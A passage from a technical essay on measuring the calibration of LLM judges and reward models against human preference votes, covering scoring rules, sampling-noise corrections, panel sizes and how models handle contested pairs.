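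Leznik showed how reducing probabilities to hard labels distorts ECE, using simulated items with known probabilities. The hard label was 1 whenever the probability was at least one half. A model that output the true probabilities had an ECE of about 0.115 with both 500 and 10,000 items, so more data did not reduce the error. An overconfident model scored better, at 0.039. The soft version of ECE was 0 for the accurate model and 0.077 for the overconfident one.

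The paper's analysis supports a narrower conclusion than its claim that ECE is the wrong measure whenever labels are probabilities. If the hard labels are drawn at random from the probabilities instead of set by a threshold, the accurate model's ECE approaches zero as the data grow. The exact zero for the soft version also depends on knowing the true probabilities, which a vote share from a small panel only estimates.

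Soft mean ECE is still a measure of calibration and not of distribution match, so Coarse scores zero on it.

### One random vote is enough for each pair

Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a single vote is a good substitute for a vote share if it comes from a randomly chosen person. They fitted a rescaling constant for a larger version of RoBERTa on half of the three-way items in ChaosNLI, then measured ECE against random votes on the other half. The ECE was 0.278 without rescaling, 0.106 with the constant fitted to majority labels, 0.032 with it fitted to vote shares, and 0.028 with it fitted to one random vote per item.

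A more flexible correction didn't make up for fitting to the wrong target. When Tao and colleagues fitted a correction with many more parameters to the majority labels, the ECE was 0.116, slightly worse than with a single constant. When they fitted the same correction to vote shares, the ECE was 0.026.

Fitting to majority labels can worsen calibration against individual votes. In a simulation where people split 70 to 30 on one group of items, the majority label for that group was always the 70% option, so fitting pushed the model's confidence towards 1. ECE against the majority labels fell from 0.033 to 0.011, while ECE against random votes rose from 0.063 to 0.096.

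The benefit of fitting to the vote share rather than the majority verdict varies between tasks. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) fitted corrections for a model that rates the severity of cyberbullying. A correction fitted to the full set of human labels came closer to the human distribution than one fitted to majority labels on all three distance measures, but the differences were modest (0.233 against 0.237 on one measure and 0.144 against 0.164 on another).

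A majority target is appropriate when the user needs to predict a panel's majority verdict. For example, someone who wants to replace an eleven-person panel with a judge needs to know how often their verdicts would match. If 70% of the population prefers one response, a judge that picks it would match the panel's verdict 92% of the time. The user can calculate this from a forecast of the vote share, but the forecast has to be right for each pair, not just on average. If a calibrated judge gives B a probability of 0.7 on every pair, but the population preference for B is 0.9 on half the pairs and 0.5 on the other half, three-person majorities would pick B on 74% of them, not the 78% calculated from the judge's forecast.

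### Pairs with a correct answer

If the request is a maths problem and A contains the wrong answer, the 30% who choose A have made a mistake rather than expressed a different preference. A judge that gives B a probability of 0.7 is then predicting how many people will miss the error, but most evaluators would rather know which answer is right. *JudgeBench* (2024) considers crowd preference a poor guide to correctness on difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, so its labels record which response is objectively correct.

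People miss errors at a substantial rate. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of long factual responses and inserted errors into one response of each pair. Three human annotators declared a tie 18% of the time on average. When they chose, they picked the more accurate response 77% of the time. A judge that gave the more accurate response a probability of 0.77 would match the votes well, but the researchers knew which response was more accurate because they had inserted the errors themselves.

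Ordinary chat comparisons contain such mistakes too. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), graduate students used search engines to fact-check 160 of the site's comparisons. They agreed with each other 5 to 10 percentage points more often than they agreed with visitors, and the paper attributes most of this gap to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors and inconsistencies had relatively little weight in people's overall scores for a response.

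When one answer is correct, taking the majority verdict can improve accuracy. If each person independently has a 70% chance of picking the correct answer, a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. Evaluators then want the probability that an answer is correct, which may differ from its vote share. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) makes this distinction for multiple-choice questions. If 60 of 100 annotators choose an option, the 0.6 is calibrated only if such options turn out to be correct 60% of the time, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be correct before the vote and each person independently has a 60% chance of being right. A seven-to-three vote then gives odds of (0.6 / 0.4)⁴, or about 5 to 1, so the leading answer is correct with probability 0.84. If people share a misconception, their votes aren't independent and the true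 probability could be far lower.

The right target therefore depends on whether the minority is mistaken or has different preferences, and the minority on a single pair can include both kinds of voter. Some people may prefer the shorter kettle answer because it is quicker to read. If that answer also recommended adding bleach to the vinegar, other people's votes for it would be dangerous mistakes, but both kinds of vote would count equally toward the vote share.

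A single probability can't separate disagreement among people from the judge's own uncertainty. An output of 0.5 could mean that people are evenly divided or that the judge doesn't know which answer is correct. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) recommends using the model's probabilities to represent the variation among people and estimating the chance of a model error separately, for example with a second model trained to predict errors.

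## How is calibration tested, and how many human votes does it take?

A calibration test compares a judge's probabilities with human votes on response pairs that were not used to build or adjust the judge. Individual votes are partly random, so even a perfectly calibrated judge shows some error in a finite test. Evaluators have to estimate how much of the measured error is noise before attributing the rest to the judge.

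### The steps of a test

1. Draw the pairs at random from the kinds of request that the judge will face, because the result holds only for pairs like those tested. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, compared two content filters by collecting opinions on 50 questions that one filter flagged and the other let through. This was an efficient way to choose between the filters, but it can't show how well either performs on ordinary questions.
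2. Randomise which response appears as A and which as B, for the panel and for the judge. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechCritic*, did this for pairs of speech recordings. They also used a public benchmark that kept each speech system in a fixed position, and there they ran their judges in both orders.
3. Collect votes from people who can't see one another's choices or the judge's output. Practice and control questions help to screen out inattentive people. Kraus and Kroll excluded six of their 86 participants this way.
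4. Keep the test pairs separate from any pairs used to write the judge's prompt, train it or rescale its probabilities. Related pairs belong on the same side of this split, so Huo and colleagues kept all recordings of the same speaker together.
5. Score the probabilities with measures and bins chosen in advance. An evaluator who tries several bin widths can often find one that gives a low error.
6. Report an interval for each score, not just the score.

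The votes also have to come from the right population and express real preferences, which are separate questions.

### What each score measures and misses

Flat and Coarse both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, because ECE doesn't measure how well a judge distinguishes between pairs, and errors within a bin can cancel out. A judge could be overconfident on coding requests and underconfident on poems and still have an ECE near zero. Computing ECE separately for each type of request would reveal this, but each figure would be based on fewer votes.

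*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves that calibration on smaller sets of items does not guarantee calibration on full rankings. A reward model that passes a pairwise calibration test may still give poorly calibrated probabilities for the order of four responses.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and a single vote, (p − Y)². If every prediction in a bin has the same value, the score splits exactly into three parts:

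Brier score = Σ (n_b / n)(p_b − y_b)² − Σ (n_b / n)(y_b − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Here p_b is the judge's probability in bin b, y_b is the fraction of votes for B in that bin, and ȳ is the fraction over all votes. The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which improves the score of a judge that separates pairs where people prefer A from pairs where they prefer B. The last term is 0.25 when B wins half of all votes, as it does on average when the order is random.

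When people disagree, even a judge that knows every population preference can't tell how the next person will vote, so no judge can reach a Brier score of zero. The lowest possible score, or irreducible part, is the average of p*(1 − p*), where p* is the population preference for each pair. For the four invented pairs used earlier, it is 0.165.

Log loss is the average of −ln(p) when the person chooses B and −ln(1 − p) when the person chooses A. It penalises confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. If the judge gives B a probability of 0.99 and the person chooses A, the loss is 4.6, and a probability of exactly 1 would make the loss infinite. Evaluators therefore usually limit probabilities to slightly above 0 and slightly below 1. Li and colleagues used limits of 0.001 and 0.999 when they trained judges with this score.

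The calibration slope and intercept come from a logistic regression of the votes on the judge's log-odds:

log-odds of a vote for B = α + β × log-odds of p

A calibrated judge has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence, and one above 1 indicates underconfidence. A nonzero intercept indicates a lean towards one position. The table gives these scores for the four invented judges.

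| | Flat | Blunt | Coarse | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (squared) | 0 | 0.0576 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0850 |
| Brier score | 0.2500 | 0.2451 | 0.1875 | 0.1650 |
| Log loss | 0.69 | 1.16 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Calibration slope | undefined | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |

Blunt, which assigns every pair 0.99 or 0.01, scores slightly better than Flat on the Brier score but much worse on log loss, because a quarter of the votes go against its 99% forecasts. Both are proper scoring rules, so a judge gets its best expected score on either by stating the true probability. But neither score alone can separate miscalibration from weak resolution, and both depend on how contested the pairs are, so a judge with a Brier score of 0.20 on one dataset may be better than a judge with 0.15 on another.

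ECE and the Brier score can also rank real judges differently. When Li and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, its stated probabilities had a better ECE than its token probabilities (0.118 against 0.129) but a worse Brier score (0.162 against 0.142). The token probabilities probably separated the pairs better, since they also agreed with the majority more often.

The slope takes fewer votes to estimate because it uses all of them at once, without bins. With probabilities spread like those of Exact, 500 single votes give a standard error of about 0.09. That is easily small enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 0.5, the degree of overconfidence that Kargi and Salinas corrected by halving their judge's score differences. The reliability diagram is still needed, because a judge that is overconfident at 0.6 and underconfident at 0.9 can have a slope of 1.

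### How sampling noise produces calibration error

Take a bin where the judge gives B a probability of 0.5 on every pair and exactly half of the population prefers B. With 50 single votes, B will rarely get exactly 25. The standard error of the vote fraction is √(0.25 / 50), or 0.071, and the average size of the gap is about 0.8 times that:

expected gap ≈ √(2/π) × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.056

The expected gap in this bin is 0.056 even though the judge has made no error. Gaps can fall on either side of the diagonal, but they don't cancel across bins because ECE uses their absolute values. If ten such bins share 500 votes, the expected ECE is also 0.056. Splitting the same votes into twenty bins raises it to about 0.08.

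The expected gap due to noise falls slowly as votes are added, from 0.028 with 200 votes per bin to 0.013 with 1,000. Measuring the vote fraction in a single bin to within 0.03, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 1,100 votes if people are evenly divided.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) used simulated models and found that the upward bias in measured expected calibration error (ECE) grows as the true error shrinks, so noise makes up a larger share of the measured ECE for better-calibrated judges.

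This bias can also distort comparisons, because its size may differ between models (*Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, 2019). With 50 votes per bin, a perfectly calibrated judge has an expected gap of 0.056 if its probabilities all lie near 0.5, but 0.025 if they all lie near 0.95. An evaluator who ranked two such judges by ECE would usually prefer the second, although both are perfectly calibrated.

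### Separating noise from error

A debiased estimator subtracts the expected noise from the measured gap. For the squared gap in one bin, the estimate is

(p_b − y_b)² − y_b(1 − y_b) / (n_b − 1)

If the judge's probability is 0.60 and B gets 33 of 50 votes (0.66), the squared gap is 0.0036 and the correction is 0.0046. Subtracting the correction leaves −0.0010, so this bin provides no evidence of miscalibration. If B gets 330 of 500 votes instead, the correction is 0.0004. Subtracting it leaves 0.0032, which corresponds to a gap of 0.056.

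*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that these estimates can be slightly negative in finite samples. Evaluators should keep the negative values when they average over bins, since replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias.

ECE uses absolute gaps, which *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* corrects only approximately, by simulation. The evaluator draws many vote fractions from a normal distribution centred on the observed fraction, with the variance expected from n_b votes. The evaluator then calculates how much the average simulated gap exceeds the original gap and subtracts that excess from the original. For a perfectly calibrated judge, this removes only about 40% of the expected gap in a bin, so the corrected ECE is still too high on average.

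*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* compared seven estimators on simulated models. When the models were perfectly calibrated, a debiased estimator with equal numbers of predictions in each bin had the second-lowest bias. A kernel-based estimator had the lowest, but its bias was very high in realistic cases. According to the paper, the choice between debiasing and a method that sets the number of bins from the data depends on how miscalibrated the evaluator expects the model to be.

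A simulated null distribution shows whether a perfectly calibrated judge could plausibly have produced the measured ECE. The evaluator takes the judge's actual probabilities, simulates one vote per pair with B winning at the stated probability, and computes ECE with the original bins. This is repeated a thousand times or more. For 500 votes in ten equal-sized bins, with stated probabilities near one half, about 5% of the simulated values exceed 0.08. If the measured ECE is 0.07, a test this small therefore can't distinguish perfect calibration from a moderate real error.

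Simulating the null distribution keeps a test's false alarms rare, but the test can still miss real miscalibration if its statistic is poor. *T-Cal* (2022), which develops a significance test for calibration, constructs a case where the ordinary binned statistic is lower on average for a miscalibrated model than for a calibrated one. The miscalibrated model is underconfident, so real outcomes are more one-sided than its probabilities. One-sided outcomes are less noisy, and the drop in noise can outweigh the added error. The debiased statistic doesn't have this problem.

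### Shared prompts and shared raters

These calculations assume that the votes are independent, but many datasets contain several pairs from the same prompt. If a judge misunderstands a prompt, it may be wrong on all of its pairs. Suppose 1,000 pairs come from 100 prompts, ten pairs each, and the judge's errors on two pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. The test is then about as informative as one with 357 independent pairs.

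Evaluators usually allow for this with a bootstrap. They draw prompts at random with replacement, taking all the pairs that belong to each one, until the new set has as many prompts as the original. They recompute the score on thousands of such sets and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This works for the Brier score, log loss, slope and agreement, but poorly for ECE, because each resample adds more noise to that already in the original sample.

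Huo and colleagues tested whether hints based on acoustic measurements improved a model's labels for speech comparisons. With the hints, agreement on the overall winner fell by 1.5 percentage points over 272 comparisons. They resampled the comparisons 20,000 times, in groups that shared a reference recording, and the 95% interval ran from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 4. The test was too small to show whether the hints helped or hurt overall agreement.

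Votes are also dependent because one person usually votes on many pairs. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in datasets of safety ratings. They simulated a comparison between a model whose answers matched human ratings and a copy with 30% of its answers altered at random. They computed the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the models were equally good.

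One dataset has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, resampling raters separately for each conversation gave a p-value for accuracy of 0.019. Resampling the same people across all conversations raised it to 0.045. In another dataset, people had rated social media comments in batches of 20. The smallest tested budget that gave a significant difference in accuracy was 500 ratings when the analysis ignored the batches and 2,500 when it accounted for them. Evaluators therefore need to record who cast each vote, even if they intend to publish only the totals.

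### Correcting for a small panel

Distribution match is harder to test, because a panel's vote share is only a noisy estimate of the population preference. Let v be the share of m independent voters who choose B. The expected squared gap between the judge and the panel is

E[(p(x) − v)²] = (p(x) − p*)² + p*(1 − p*) / m

The derivation starts by splitting p(x) − v into (p(x) − p*) − (v − p*). The second bracket has mean zero, so the cross term disappears when we square and take the expectation. This leaves the judge's squared error plus the variance of the vote share, which is p*(1 − p*)/m for m independent votes.

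The last term depends on the unknown p*, but the votes themselves provide an estimate. The expected value of v(1 − v) is p*(1 − p*)(m − 1)/m, so v(1 − v)/(m − 1) has an expected value of exactly p*(1 − p*)/m. Subtracting it gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's squared error:

(p(x) − v)² − v(1 − v) / (m − 1)

It is the same correction as for a bin, with the votes on one pair in place of the votes in one bin.

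In the kettle example, the judge gave 0.7 and six of ten people chose B. The squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is 0.24/9, or 0.027, so the estimate is −0.017. A squared error can't be negative, so the estimate is meaningless for this pair alone. If the population preference is 0.7, the judge is exactly right and the estimates should average zero over all possible panels, although no single panel of ten gives zero. A seven-to-three split for B gives −0.023, and a unanimous vote for B gives +0.09. Averaging the estimates over many pairs cancels these errors and leaves the judge's mean squared error.

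The correction can be large. In the English–Japanese test set of Huo and colleagues, 276 comparisons had three votes each. The votes were unanimous for 160 pairs and split two to one for 116. The correction is 0 for a unanimous pair and 0.111 for a split pair, which averages 0.047 over the 276 pairs. A judge whose predictions matched the population preferences exactly would still have a mean squared gap of 0.047 from these vote shares, equivalent to missing by about 0.22 on each pair.

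With ten votes per pair, the noise term can't exceed 0.025. Li and colleagues used ten simulated votes and reported a mean squared error of 0.084 for the rescaled Gemma judge, so most of that figure is real error. With three votes per pair, noise could account for as much as 0.083. Subtracting the noise term doesn't change the order of judges scored on the same votes, because the term is the same for each.

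### One vote per pair or several?

With a single vote, the squared gap is just the Brier score for that pair:

E[(p(x) − Y)²] = (p(x) − p*)² + p*(1 − p*)

The last term is the same for every judge, so if two judges score the same pairs, the difference between their Brier scores estimates the difference between their mean squared errors against the population preference. One vote per pair can therefore show which judge is closer to the population, though not how close either one is. For example, Exact beats Coarse by 0.0225 on the Brier score, and about 230 single votes would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level.

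The same algebra can be used to check published results. If both scores are computed from the same votes, the Brier score exceeds the mean squared error against the vote share v by the average of v(1 − v), so the difference should be the same for every judge. In Li and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-9B, the difference ranges from 0.018 to 0.039 across methods, so their Brier scores probably use majority verdicts as labels. If so, those scores are unsuitable for measuring how well a judge forecasts individual votes.

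One vote per pair is also enough to test calibration, but not distribution match. Coarse gives 0.75 to two pairs whose population preferences for B are 0.9 and 0.6. Single votes on these pairs would favour B 75% of the time on average, just as they would if both preferences were 0.75 and Coarse were exactly right.

Two votes per pair can distinguish these cases. Two random people agree 67% of the time on average if the preferences are 0.9 and 0.6, but 62.5% of the time if both are 0.75. For two votes Y₁ and Y₂, the corrected estimate simplifies to (p − Y₁)(p − Y₂). This estimate is very noisy for a single pair, so it has to be averaged over at least several hundred pairs.

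### How to divide a budget of votes

A calibration test works best when the votes are spread over as many pairs as possible. Suppose the judge gives 0.7 to a group of pairs, half with a population preference of 0.9 and half with 0.5. With 1,000 votes on 1,000 different pairs, the standard error of the vote fraction is 0.014. With ten votes on each of 100 pairs, it is 0.024, about the same as with 370 votes on 370 different pairs. Repeated votes reduce the uncertainty about each pair, but with fewer pairs, the result depends more on which ones happen to be sampled.

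Dorner and Hardt (2024) reached a similar conclusion for classifiers in *Don't Label Twice*. They proved that labelling more items once each is better than labelling fewer items repeatedly and taking majority votes when the goal is to identify the more accurate of two classifiers with a fixed budget of noisy labels.

Studies of human disagreement have recommended nearly the opposite. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between models on seven datasets. With the total number of ratings fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer per item on more items. Pandita and colleagues found that the number of ratings needed depends on how the models are scored. When they scored models by the distance between the model's label distribution and the human one, 1,000 ratings were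 enough for significance on all three datasets, even after they accounted for shared raters where they could. The best allocation was 100 ratings on each of 10 items for two datasets and 20 ratings on each of 50 items for the third. When they scored models by accuracy against the most common human label, they needed between 2,500 and 10,000 ratings.

Two features of these simulations favour large panels. First, the models' answers were samples, like the human votes, so extra ratings per item reduced the noise in the models' distributions as well as the human one. A judge that outputs a probability has no such sampling noise. Second, the simulations created the weaker model by altering answers at random on all items, so a few items were enough to reveal the difference. Real judges usually fail only on some kinds of request, and ten items could easily miss those.

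We can work out a more suitable allocation for estimating a judge's mean squared error against the population preference. The best panel size is roughly

m = 1 + 1.4 × (average of p*(1 − p*)) / (standard deviation of the judge's squared error across pairs)

The three-vote speech comparisons imply an average p*(1 − p*) of 0.14. If the judge's squared error has a standard deviation of 0.05 across pairs, the formula gives five votes per pair. If the standard deviation is 0.02, it gives eleven. If the error were the same on every pair, a larger panel would always be better under the formula, which helps to explain the 100 ratings per item in the simulations. The formula accounts for the number of votes but not the cost of producing pairs, so it gives too small a panel where new pairs are expensive.

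### Evidence on panel size

Small panels also limit how strongly any judge can correlate with them. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) used people's five-point ratings of how safe 494 street photographs looked. The researchers split each photograph's raters into two halves and measured how closely the halves agreed. From this they estimated that a perfect model could reach a correlation of at most 0.37 with single ratings, 0.78 with averages of ten and 0.87 with averages of twenty.

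The ceiling depends on how much people disagree. Raters of the photographs disagreed a lot, differing by 1.17 points on average. A similar calculation for the speech comparisons gives ceilings of about 0.66 with one vote per pair, 0.84 with three and 0.94 with ten, provided A and B each win half the votes overall. A judge's correlation of 0.6 with human preferences would therefore be close to the ceiling with one vote per pair but mediocre with ten.

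Kraus and Kroll studied the effect of total sample size. Eighty people each judged whether ten questions from a set of 50 called for a subjective or value-based response, answering yes, maybe or no. This gave 800 answers, or about 16 per question. Kraus and Kroll averaged the answers to each question and plotted the distribution of the 50 averages, then redrew the plot with random samples of 100, 300 and 600 answers. As the samples grew, the curves approached the curve for all 800. Kraus and Kroll conclude that the full sample approximates the whole population of users.

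The plot doesn't support that conclusion, because samples drawn from a set of 800 answers must approach the full set as they grow, whether or not 800 is enough. A sample of 600 contains three-quarters of the answers. The smaller samples do show how misleading a few answers can be, since 100 answers are only two per question, but the paper doesn't quantify the difference. A stronger check would compare two panels with no members in common, as Nie and colleagues did with their second panel of 100.

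Huo and colleagues collected three votes on most of their comparisons, but had all 20 Japanese listeners vote on 30 anchor comparisons to test whether three-person majorities match those of a larger panel. They report that a randomly chosen panel member agreed with the panel's majority 85.8% of the time, but that member's own vote counts toward the majority. They don't report how often the larger panel reached a different verdict. Judging from the numbers of unanimous and split panels, two listeners agreed on only 72% of the three-vote comparisons.

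Comparing each listener's vote only with the other listeners' votes would avoid this problem, but Huo and colleagues explain that this fails with panels of three, because removing a majority vote from a two-to-one split leaves a tie. With 20 votes, the remaining panel is large enough, so the anchors are useful despite their small number.

With 20 votes, it is also possible to calculate exactly how stable a smaller panel's verdict would be. If 16 of the 20 listeners prefer B, a majority of three chosen at random will favour B 91% of the time. If only 12 prefer B, the figure drops to 66%. Of the 14 anchors in the English–Japanese test set, ten had a majority of at least 16 and four had a smaller one, so three-person verdicts are probably reliable on most of these comparisons but not on the contested ones. But 30 anchors are too few to estimate precisely how often the larger panel would overturn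 a verdict. If it overturned three of the 30, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 2% to 27%.

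## How well calibrated are judges and reward models, and do they recognise contested pairs?

Before correction, some reward models are very well calibrated and others are clearly overconfident, depending on their training labels and on how closely the test pairs resemble the training pairs. Prompted judges have mostly been overconfident, as in the results above for GPT-4-turbo, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-9B. In a detailed 2024 study, reward models were about as confident on contested pairs, where people disagreed, as on pairs where people agreed.

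### Reward models on familiar data

In 2022, Bai and colleagues published an early check of how well reward models are calibrated. Crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's models and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In a second task, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. To have enough test data, the researchers held back 35% of the comparisons instead of their usual 5%. They grouped the test pairs by the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, then compared its accuracy in each group with the Bradley–Terry prediction.

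The reward models for helpfulness alone were very well calibrated, while those for both tasks were slightly underconfident. The plot for the mixed data pools the two tasks, so it can't show which one caused the underconfidence.

The result covers only pairs on which the crowdworker had a definite preference, because the researchers left out ties and the preferences that crowdworkers recorded as weakest. Suppose that people choose the favoured response in 75% of the remaining comparisons at some score difference. If the filter had removed a fifth of the original comparisons, and people were evenly divided on those, the rate over all comparisons would be 70%. A reward model calibrated on the filtered data would be overconfident by 5 percentage points on unfiltered comparisons.

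Each comparison also had only one vote, so the test could show that the probabilities were right on average, but not whether the reward model gave lower probabilities to contested pairs.

### Calibration against a designated answer

Thies and colleagues tested newer reward models in 2026 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four responses to each prompt. Its creators designated one of the four as correct, so the standard of comparison is an answer key and not a human panel. The researchers took the leaderboard's Bradley–Terry reward models and converted their scores with the four-response version of the formula:

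P(response i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))

Here r_i is the score of response i. (The paper's formula omits the exponentials, which works only if r is already an exponentiated score, since raw scores can be negative.) They pooled the probabilities for all four responses, sorted them into ten equal-width bins and computed expected calibration error (ECE).

Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate. Calibration was most closely related to accuracy on safety and on detecting off-topic responses, and least closely to accuracy on maths and on following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two categories, whereas a small slip can make a maths answer completely wrong.

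Some of the link between accuracy and calibration is arithmetic. If a reward model always gives one response a probability near 1 and picks the correct response in a fraction a of cases, its ECE under this method is (1 − a)/2. That is 0.15 at 70% accuracy and 0.05 at 90%. The more accurate model looks much better calibrated, even though both models give their wrong choices a probability near 1.

These results don't show how well a reward model predicts votes. Even if 40% of people would choose one of the other three responses, the benchmark always counts the designated one as correct. A reward model that predicted the human vote shares exactly would therefore look underconfident, as the perfect forecaster did against majority verdicts. The answer key is the better standard for a maths problem, but most disagreements in ordinary chat data have other causes.

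### Why people disagree about responses

*Diverging Preferences* examined individual votes in two datasets of real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs, each compared by four of 189 annotators, who could also declare a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Its roughly 1,000 annotators rated responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between two ratings as a preference.

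The researchers counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and classified the reasons for the disagreement, of which a pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
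| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

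Errors were involved in at most a quarter of the contested pairs, and they are the only cause of disagreement that makes some voters wrong. The percentages are rough, because the researchers used 100 pairs from each dataset to develop the categories and 50 more to check them. Three of the researchers labelled the second set independently and agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, length was the most common cause in both datasets, and preferring a shorter answer isn't a mistake.

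### Reward-model confidence on contested pairs

The researchers trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They trained one version on the majority verdict for each pair and another on every annotator's vote as a separate example. The table gives the average probability that the reward model assigned to the response it favoured. "Clear" means that no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and "strongly contested" means that each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

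| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Mostly rated as ties | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Contested | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly contested | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| All | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

On MultiPref, the reward models were as confident about contested pairs as about clear ones, and slightly more confident about the strongly contested pairs. On HelpSteer2, confidence was lower on contested pairs, but only by 0.03 to 0.04. The reward models detected ties to some extent, since their confidence was lowest on pairs that most annotators rated as equal.

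A reward model that predicted the population preference exactly would have shown a much larger difference. Suppose 95% of people prefer the same response on half of the pairs and 60% do on the other half. With four voters per pair, the exact predictions would average 0.89 when the vote was unanimous and 0.66 when it was split.

We can't read the calibration error on contested pairs directly from the table, because the researchers used the same votes to identify those pairs and to measure calibration. If 80% of the population preferred one response in every pair, four random voters would still disagree on 59% of the pairs, and the preferred response would get only 66% of the votes on those pairs. A correct forecast of 0.8 would therefore look overconfident by 0.14 on the contested pairs and underconfident by 0.20 on the unanimous ones. To avoid this, evaluators can identify contested pairs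 with one set of votes and measure calibration with another, or group pairs by something known before the vote, such as the difference in length between the two responses.

The study also used AUROC to measure how well low confidence identifies contested pairs. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley–Terry reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two larger reward models from other developers did no better on MultiPref. Skywork, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.494. Nemotron, with 70 billion, scored 0.400, which means it was more confident about the contested pair in about 60% of comparisons.

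### How average calibration hides opposite errors

Training the reward model on all votes brought its average confidence close to the right level. On MultiPref, its average confidence was 0.647, and the response it scored higher matched individual annotators' choices 64.8% of the time. When it was trained on majority labels, average confidence was 0.762 and the match rate was 66.3%. (The comparison is approximate, because tied votes probably count towards the first figure but not the second.) But the reward model trained on all votes still couldn't distinguish contested pairs from clear ones.

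Both can be true if, for example, a judge gives the option it prefers a probability of 0.80 on every pair, while people are much more divided on some pairs than on others.

| | Share of pairs | Judge's probability | Votes for its favourite | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs | 60% | 0.80 | 90% | underconfident by 0.10 |
| Contested pairs | 40% | 0.80 | 65% | overconfident by 0.15 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.80 | 80% | none |

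The ECE over all pairs is zero because the two errors cancel. Rescaling the probabilities can't help, because both groups have the same output and would change by the same amount. An evaluator who accepts verdicts at 0.8 or above without human review would accept all the contested ones, and people would agree with only 65% of those on average.

The judge would also become miscalibrated if the mix of requests changed. On a creative-writing service where 80% of pairs were contested, people would choose the response it preferred in 70% of votes, so its unchanged confidence of 0.80 would be too high by 0.10. A calibration result therefore transfers to a new mix of requests only if the judge is calibrated within each group of pairs.

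### Do prompted judges recognise contested pairs?

*Diverging Preferences* also tested a prompted judge, using the Arena-Hard benchmark's prompt, which allows ties. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner on 73.1% of clear pairs and 73.8% of contested ones. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner on 64.6% of clear pairs, 57.3% of contested ones and 65.0% of strongly contested ones.

The researchers argue that an ideal judge would call contested pairs ties. That seems too strict for a judge that gives only verdicts. If three of four people prefer B, the pair is contested, but B is still the correct prediction of the majority's choice. The judge should instead show the division by giving B a probability near 0.75. The experiment shows that evaluators can't rely on the judge's ties to find pairs that divide people, but it doesn't measure calibration because it recorded no probabilities.

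In the persuasion experiment in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 288 people compared 50 pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics. Most of the pairs were highly contested. Each person judged ten pairs, which gave about 58 votes per pair. The model's choices correlated significantly with the human vote shares. It agreed with the majority on 72% of pairs, but with so few pairs the 95% interval is wide, from about 58% to 83%. The experiment compared the model's choices with the votes, so it can't show whether the model could predict how divided people were.

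*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) ran Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 times on each response pair at a temperature of 1.2, to imitate the variation among people. It validated the resulting fractions by correlating them with the human proportions. Correlation ignores scale, so it can't show whether a judge is calibrated. If people's vote shares on three pairs are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, a judge with fractions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 has a perfect correlation but is badly overconfident.

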